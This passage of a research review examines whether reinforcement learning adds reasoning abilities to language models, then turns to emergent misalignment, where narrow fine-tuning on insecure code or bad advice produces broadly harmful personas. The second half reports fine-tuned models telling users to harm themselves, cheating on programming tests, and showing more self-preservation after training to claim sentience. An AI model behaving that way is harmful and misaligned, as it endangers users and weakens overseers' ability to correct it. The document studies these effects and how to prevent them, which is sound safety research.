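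Cai and colleagues' compressed updates suggest that the source of the training answers and the training method both matter. The strongest rank-1 components preserved far more of the score when the model had trained on its own answers than when it had trained on another model's, and they preserved all of it only after RL.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that the training method matters, because SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well in practice than RL, but it offers no data to support this. It suggests that the few bits RL provides are all about success, while in SFT the gradients for incidental tokens overwhelm that information.

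One way RL could avoid that noise is by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all four answers to a problem begin with the same word, the gradient for that word is the same in each. The four rewards minus their average add up to zero, so the effects on the opening word cancel. SFT on the correct answers alone would make the word more likely, even though it had nothing to do with getting the problem right. A direct test would be to train the same 13 numbers with SFT on the model's own correct answers and compare the result with GRPO.

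## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If training 13 parameters is enough to improve a model's mathematics, RL may only make the model more likely to give answers it could already write. Some researchers think this is all current RL does. Others think RL combines existing skills into new ones, allowing the trained model to solve problems the base model could not.

### The pass@k crossover

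Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL while varying k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than the RL version did. Results on programming and on mathematics with images followed the same pattern.

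A made-up test with two problems shows how RL can raise one score and lower the other. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 2% | 21% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 56% |

RL more than doubles the score for single attempts, but it makes a correct answer to problem B twenty times rarer, so the model usually fails to solve it in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's results on Minerva Math. After RL, the number of problems the model solved nearly every time increased, and so did the number it never solved.

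Two other results suggested that the RL models' answers came from the base model. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. The base model also gave the tokens in the RL model's answers high probabilities, similar to those it gave the tokens in its own more typical answers, though this check covered only two problems.

Unlike the RL-trained models, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect abilities gained from another model, which makes the lack of improvement after RL stronger evidence that RL added no new ones.

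### Composing old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL does teach new skills. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double each letter, so g(f(ab)) is bbaa. RL on such combinations taught the model to handle pairs it had not practiced and chains of more than two functions. This ability also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

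Yuan and colleagues reply to the pass@k argument in a blog post about the same experiments. They say the gap closes at large k only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. If a base model solves 95% of a test within 256 attempts, RL can raise that score by at most five percentage points, however much it has taught the model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how better versions of old skills could amount to a new one. Suppose that a problem takes five steps and that a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the problem 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time. Repeated attempts would give these results:

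| Chance per step | One attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 2% | 27% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 77% | about 100% | about 100% |

Wang and colleagues would say that the first model lacks the ability, because it will probably fail all 128 attempts. It has the ability by Yue and colleagues' standard, because 1,024 attempts nearly always include a correct answer. The two groups agree about how the model performs and disagree only about whether to call that an ability.

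The difference matters in practice on longer problems. A model with a 0.3 probability of getting each step right completes 20 steps about once in 29 billion attempts, which is too many to sample. At 0.9 per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. RL that produced this improvement would let the model solve problems it would practically never have solved before, without teaching it any new kind of step.

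Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, using four calculation systems they generated for the purpose. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25, and the model adds two settings letter by letter, wrapping around after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

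The base models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, 22.6% of those problems passed a threshold of one correct answer in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so chance can't explain a jump to 60%.

Some of the base models' failures may have been problems with the answer format or the unfamiliar notation. Only a correct final answer in a box counted, and the models earned almost no reward at the start of training, even on single operations. The proposed mechanism still has some support, because the product of a model's success rates on the individual steps correlated well with its success on whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). RL also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

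### What counts as having an ability

Because lucky guesses can raise pass@k, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On 25 GSM8K problems, the base model succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. For the RL model, the count was 23 out of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model produced valid reasoning for five of six such problems, and the RL model for four of six. The samples are small, but they show that the base model was doing more than guessing. Guessing is an even less plausible explanation for success on the programming tests, where a program has to pass every check.

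The choice of k is harder to defend. With enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a proof, so every model can solve a problem at some k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which people can afford. The limit of a model's abilities then depends partly on the price of computing.

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, treat failure in K attempts as a result for that number of attempts, not as a measure of what the model can do. They sorted logic problems by whether a model solved them on the first attempt, within eight more attempts, or not at all. They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the second group. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on LogiQA 2.0, a multiple-choice test, rose from 50.3% to 62.6%.

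The improvement came from problems that the model solved within the first few extra attempts. Problems that took many more attempts added nothing overall, and training on the official answers to problems the model never solved lowered its accuracy. An answer that turns up once in three attempts seems more useful for training than one that turns up once in hundreds. Since these are multiple-choice problems, some of the rare successes were probably guesses with poor reasoning.

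Whether one success in a thousand counts as an ability also depends on whether anyone can recognize the success. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model a thousand times and keep the program that passes. But a student who wants the answer to a homework problem can't tell which of a thousand solutions is correct. For the student, RL that raises the success rate to 50% gives the model a new ability.

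### The edge of competence

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what an ordinary model's pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models, with 100 million weights, from scratch. The pretraining data consisted of arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, written as stories about things like animals in a zoo. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

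On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The gains on longer problems disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

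This result explains much of the conflict in the evidence. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics, which is common in pretraining data, while Yuan and colleagues used tasks that the model was very unlikely to have seen.

Difficulty matters so much because GRPO learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent answers is mixed with probability

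1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For groups of eight, this is 0.8% when p is 0.001, 57% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.5. As the model improves, it gets more signal from problems that once gave almost none, so training can gradually extend beyond what the model could do at first.

RL still needs some relevant pretraining to build on. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a new kind of story appeared in pretraining, always with two-operation problems. When these stories made up at least 1% of the data, RL could extend the model's skill in that setting to problems with 20 operations, but at 0.1% or less it failed. Adding a stage of training before RL, on problems near the edge of the model's ability, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same total computing power.

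*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar threshold for combining skills. The models solved chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around as on a clock. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but produced no improvement when fine-tuning had covered only the separate calculations.

That is in tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions after learning only the functions themselves. They also found that RL on single functions did not teach combination, whereas Wang and colleagues got longer calculations from practice on single steps. The results fit together better if solving a chain requires the model both to attempt it and to get every step right. The instruction-trained models that Wang and colleagues used presumably already worked through expressions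 piece by piece and lacked only accuracy. A model that almost never attempts a chain gains little from more accurate steps and gives RL on chains few successes to reward.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on tasks that require several skills at once. This also improved the individual skills, while training only on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

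### Which combinations RL can learn

Whether RL teaches a model to combine skills also depends on the kind of combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they still failed on problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models were trained to write programs that simulate moving objects. Their success on combinations they had not practiced, such as moving boxes with gravity, rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The paper's explanation is that a program can merge two existing modules, while a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning. In both studies, success on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach mostly stayed near zero after RL.

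Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained with, and it produced expressions with new shapes. It mastered shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep ones, and it remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

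An experiment with an artificial language of symbols gives more direct evidence that RL can produce new methods. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer learned during pretraining to replace symbols one rule at a time. It was then trained with RL that rewarded only correct final results. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts.

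Because the rules are known, researchers can check whether each step in an answer applies a single rule, uses a valid shortcut or is a mistake. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of language and reports that pretraining did not include the shortcuts the model later used. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains leveled off, which supports the claim that RL does more than this kind of SFT.

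### Curriculum RL

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a small amount of outside help to get RL started on problems that a model never solves. They sample 256 answers to each training problem to measure its difficulty for the model. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the model trains on these solutions with SFT. They then run GRPO on problems suited to the model's current level. They repeat the cycle three times.

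Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, and curriculum training made 226 of these solvable. The trained models still failed to solve 350 problems in total, so these must include 38 that the base models could solve.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from RL. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises pass@k, and Cai and colleagues did not test the effect of the teacher's solutions without the RL that followed. Even fewer than 50 solutions per round could have mattered, because they targeted exactly the problems where the model was stuck.

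Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 49.8% on MATH-500, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 77.1% for the same model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning solves none of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at the first attempt and only five within 256 attempts. The older Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, solves 12 within 256. The evaluation probably missed many correct answers, perhaps by cutting them off. If so, training that made answers shorter or tidier would raise pass@256 without adding ability.

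### Format first, then reasoning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the form of answers from their correctness and also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. People can interpret many of these directions. Separately trained autoencoders number their directions arbitrarily, so the researchers trained a single autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints. Each direction then had the same meaning throughout training.

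In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, RL substantially changed only about ten of 12,288 directions in a late layer. The ones that grew stronger responded to such things as arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding these directions to the base model's activations had about the same effect as RL:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
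|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

So most of the measured gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of problems it answered correctly in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They consider this a modest but real improvement in reasoning. The percentages seem to come from a test of about 120 problems. The gain would then be 13 problems, and part of it may be due to chance.

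They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right after it. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 random attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. The longer training was done on a different model, so this test doesn't show whether the base version of that model could have solved the additional problems.

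A comparison with prompting suggests that whether RL adds new abilities depends on how hard the problems are. Putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached through RL. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from RL, which raised it to 61.4%.

Du and colleagues also found a group of directions that the RL model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that RL added. The directions stayed active throughout the RL model's answers but faded during the base model's. RL apparently changed how the model sustains a calculation, and a fixed addition to one layer could not reproduce that change.

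### Memorized test problems

Memorization could also explain Qwen's large gains. If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the test problems and their answers, a small shift toward the right style could be enough to make the model recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this contamination makes Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500, AMC and AIME unreliable. It notes that methods with little or no real supervision produced large gains for Qwen but seldom for Llama.

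To rule out memorization, one study used newly generated arithmetic problems of any desired length. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what its base version could do, while random or wrong rewards did not. The result weakens the case that RL adds new abilities on familiar benchmarks but strengthens it elsewhere, because correct rewards taught the model something it could not have recalled.

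Contamination would also distort the pass@k comparison. A base model that has memorized an answer will eventually produce it, so at large k the model will look better at reasoning than it is. Contamination can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because they found the same crossover with Llama and on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, many of which are too recent to be in the older models' training data.

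The competition scores show no clear sign of memorization either. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 after the 2024 AIME and before the 2025 one. Cai and colleagues measured a pass@256 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B of 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 26.7% on the 2025 problems. The Instruct version did better on the 2025 problems, with 53.3% compared to 46.7% on the 2024 ones. Each year has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to four problems and two problems, which is too few to mean much.

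The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists contamination among the main weaknesses of current reasoning benchmarks. The experiments with invented functions, calculation systems and symbol languages largely avoid contamination, but their tasks are less like the mathematics that people want models to do.

### What the size of an update can prove

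TinyLoRA's 26 bytes must rely on mathematics that was already in the model's weights, but the model may not have been able to solve the problems before training. In the 20-step example, a single trained number might make every step more reliable and so raise the success rate from one in 29 billion attempts to one in eight. That would look like elicitation when measured in bits, as with EDL, but it would be a new ability in terms of the problems the model can solve in practice.

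We also can't tell from the small size of an update how the base model learned what it knows. The same 13 numbers could bring out a skill learned from millions of varied examples or a set of memorized answers. Nor does a large update mean that training added a new ability, because full fine-tuning changes billions of weights even when training a few numbers would have been enough.

These results also don't establish a limit on what RL can add to larger models. Most of the experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and some ran for only 100 training steps. Much larger RL-trained systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026. In May, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model can't have memorized the proof, because none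 existed. But the proof alone doesn't show whether the ability to find it came from pretraining or from RL. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the base model solves the same problem when given as many attempts as the trained system had.

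## How small updates change a model's persona

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its test scores. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this spread of bad behavior from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. Later studies produced the effect with an update as small as a single rank-1 adapter.

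### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, such as letting any user change a file. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful purpose, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the change, and what the examples imply about their author's intentions seems to matter.

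The usual test has eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on these eight questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. The rate on the eight questions was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

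### Persona directions

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a set of traits that the model can already portray. Researchers look for such a persona as a direction in the model's activations. Drake and Eberstadt averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference:

P = mean activations on misaligned answers − mean activations on aligned answers

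They then measured the drift Δ, which is how far fine-tuning had moved the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts. The cosine shows how closely the drift follows the persona direction:

cos(Δ, P) = (Δ · P) / (|Δ| |P|)

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 2) on misaligned answers and (2, 2) on aligned ones. P, the difference between these averages, is then (3, 0). A drift of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with P, a drift of (0, 4) has a cosine of 0, and a drift of (−3, 4) has a cosine of −0.6. In Qwen2.5-32B, where the residual stream has 5,120 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

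*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that earlier work found a strong correlation between how far a model shifted along a persona vector and how much it showed the corresponding trait. The earlier work also proposed comparing training data with the vector to flag suspicious datasets before training.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far their fine-tuned models had moved back toward the base model. All the instruction-trained versions had moved a long way back, but those trained on secure code stayed aligned, so erosion alone was not enough to cause misalignment. Only low-rank training on insecure code moved models toward the persona direction. This result is partly a consequence of the researchers having derived the direction from models trained in that same way,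 but it held across five training runs.

### Rank and the spread of misbehavior

Drake and Eberstadt's main finding is that the training method can determine whether misbehavior spreads. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3%. For the base version of the model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. The difference held across four training runs with each method.

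They then varied the rank. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which can lower the misalignment rate without improving the model's character, so the third column counts only coherent answers in prose:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
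| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest update changed the model's behavior most broadly, but the model learned the task best at rank 64. The cosine similarity with the persona direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 with full fine-tuning.

The drop from about 83 misaligned answers to 10, out of 800 at each rank, is too large to be a sampling accident. But the researchers trained only one model at each rank, and models trained with identical settings can differ a lot. One of their other LoRA models gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. The effect also depends on model size, since the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank.

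### A cheap way to lower the loss

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update is too constrained to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. The base model already contains a malicious persona that is somewhat likely to write such code, so a small update can lower the loss by strengthening that persona. Because the persona affects the model's responses on every subject, the misbehavior spreads beyond code. With a higher rank or full fine-tuning, the model can learn the narrow task directly, without strengthening the persona.

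To test this, they pushed the model's activations slightly along the persona direction before fine-tuning and measured how fast the loss changed. On insecure code the slope was −0.52, so the push made the training answers more likely. A random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was only −0.004, as one would expect if the persona no longer helped the model predict the training answers.

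However, the slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep as the slope on insecure code. Most of the benefit therefore comes from something the two kinds of code share, and only the rest can reflect malice.

It's also unclear what kind of capacity limits a rank-1 adapter. For this model, the adapter has about 8.4 million trained parameters, or about 1,400 for each of the 6,000 examples. It is therefore more likely to be limited by having only one direction in each matrix than by how much information it can store.

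Two further tests provide evidence against other explanations for the low rate of misalignment under full fine-tuning. Penalizing large weight changes kept the update small, but misalignment stayed at or below about 1%, so the size of the update does not explain the low rate. The rate also stayed at or below 0.75% at every point the researchers checked during training, so the model did not become misaligned early and recover later.

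### Overtly harmful training data

Full fine-tuning does not prevent the spread when the training examples are openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets and had the harmfulness of each one rated separately. The last column gives the steepness of the loss along the persona direction after training:

| Training data | Harm rating | Misaligned answers | Steepness |
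|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The most openly harmful data did not cause the most misalignment, but steepness correctly ranks the four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. With only four datasets, a measure unrelated to misalignment would get this order right by chance one time in 24.

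The researchers propose that the model represents bad medical advice as close to general malice, so learning to give it makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the training method. They suggest that insecure code is farther from malice, so learning to write it causes broad misalignment only when capacity is scarce. They acknowledge that their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code, so this difference remains a hypothesis.

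Other models don't follow the same pattern. Drake and Eberstadt cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. In their own tests on Google's Gemma-2-27B, training raised the rate of insecure code from 10% to 21%, but the model gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the control. A developer therefore can't assume that a higher rank or full fine-tuning will confine bad behavior to the trained task in a new model.

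### Transplanting and removing a persona

To test whether a persona direction causes misbehavior or only correlates with it, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time (about 23 per run of 800 answers), compared with about 1.1% (about 9 per run) when they added random directions of the same length.

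The effect is small but specific to the persona direction. In a larger test, this direction produced misaligned answers 3.55% of the time, spread over all eight questions, while a direction for positive or negative sentiment did so 0.38% of the time. The 2.83% figure is an average over three source models. The researchers excluded a fourth because it had given too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

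Deleting a direction had a larger effect. In a model trained on bad medical advice, deleting its own persona direction from a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while deleting a random direction changed little. Deleting the direction found with insecure code didn't reduce misaligned answers, so the two kinds of training don't produce exactly the same persona. After a correction for directions that are prominent in any text, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27. Directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

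### Steering, inoculation and blocking during training

Trying to prevent misbehavior by pushing a model away from the persona direction that causes it can make misbehavior more common. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. The increase was similar in all three training runs. Pushing in random directions instead lowered the rate to between 15% and 19%.

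The likely reason is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the medical data favor a value of 2 along the persona direction and the researchers subtract 4 during training. The weights must then produce 6 to reach 2, so the model's value rises to 6 when the subtraction stops. By the same logic, adding the persona direction during training should reduce what the weights learn, and the earlier work on persona vectors did this to prevent unwanted traits.

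Another precaution is to change what the training examples imply. In inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, the training prompts openly ask for the bad behavior. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. With this framing, the rate of misaligned answers after rank-32 training fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-trained model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. This fits their explanation, since a model can predict the code without a malicious persona if it is following a reasonable request.

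But inoculation also reduced what the model learned. The share of its code that was insecure fell from 28% to 10% when it answered without the security framing. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) found that an inoculated model can pass general tests for misalignment but still be misaligned on prompts like those in training.

Drake and Eberstadt also deleted the persona direction from the activations throughout training on insecure code, then restored it for the test. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The model kept most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time instead of 10.4%. They trained only one model for each version of this test, but the result is good evidence that blocking a persona can limit the spread of misalignment without preventing the model from learning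 the task.

### Blocking a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, differences in its activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the subspace formed by the four strongest directions of difference. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 51%, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.1%.

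Adding the vector for this persona to the original model's activations made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, with no change to its weights. A random vector of the same length produced none. The original model could therefore already produce this persona, so fine-tuning only had to make it the default.

Nadaf then deleted the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Misalignment fell by about a third when Nadaf deleted the persona subspace only after training.

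The deletion also kept the model from learning what the data taught, which makes the 0.0% less impressive. The model gave bad advice in the subject it was trained on 90% of the time without the deletion and never with it, so it had no bad advice to spread to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges that deleting the subspace may have removed the model's capacity to portray any bad character.

Blocking the same subspace in the weight gradient had almost no effect. Nadaf removed the part of each gradient that would make the trained matrices write directly into the subspace. The model then gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% with unmodified gradients. This test trained only two types of matrix, while the activation test trained seven, so each result can be compared only with its own control.

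Nadaf's explanation is that the model reads the persona from this subspace, but training does not have to write to it directly. For example, a matrix could write in another direction that later layers already convert into persona activations. Filtering the gradient does not prevent this, but deleting the subspace from the activations removes the persona activations regardless of which weights produced them.

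Editing the weights after training also failed. Nadaf subtracted the persona part of the weight change from models that others had trained on harmful advice, but the models remained misaligned. That part made up only 0.3% of the change.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Work from October and November 2026 tries to predict the spread before or during training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject. The rate of such answers in that subject predicted the rate in another subject through the formula

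Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants depend on the pair of subjects. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Rate in the training subject | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% |

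When the five models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, a single line fitted to all of them explained 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

These results limit what one can conclude about rank. Changing the LoRA rank hardly affected β for unsafe advice, and training less intensively reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank experiment, by contrast, the spread shrank while insecure code generally became more common. Mukherjee and colleagues used openly harmful advice and smaller models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

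The location of the update mattered more. In the same medical example, training only the first three layers gave a β of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Training late layers could therefore teach the unsafe behavior with less spread to other subjects. Flattery, however, spread equally far in both cases.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined each of three subjects with each of four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. So a model that had learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary.

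The context in which a model learns a behavior also affects how far the behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviors, including flattery and a habit of mentioning goblins. Each model was trained under one of 15 system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the more closely the behavior stayed tied to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

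One experiment tested whether a behavior stays tied to its training prompt because the model already responds differently under that prompt. A model was first trained to respond under an unusual prompt as it did by default, and then trained under that prompt to cheat on programming tests. It cheated 2.0 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under others, compared with 34.6 points when the first step was skipped. This may help explain inoculation, in which the training prompt explicitly requests the bad behavior. Such a request could tie the behavior to a context where the model already responds very differently than it does by default.

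Predicting which traits will change is harder. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show each of 24 traits, using 50 example answers per trait, and measured the effect on the other 23. They then compared ways of predicting these side effects:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the result |
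|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

The third row shows that many side effects hardly depend on which trait the training targets. In Qwen3.5-9B, these shared side effects moved the model toward its base version, so erosion occurs, though it did not cause misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. Training for harmless traits could also have harmful side effects. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased its tendency toward self-preservation.

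### What counts as broad misalignment

A model's character can change even when its misalignment rate is low. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but their discrimination rate rose by 18% of the distance between its original value and 100%. Drake and Eberstadt used the same eight questions, so their fully fine-tuned models may have changed in ways the test could not detect.

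The standard questions measure the overall size of a change fairly well but are less informative about which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change.

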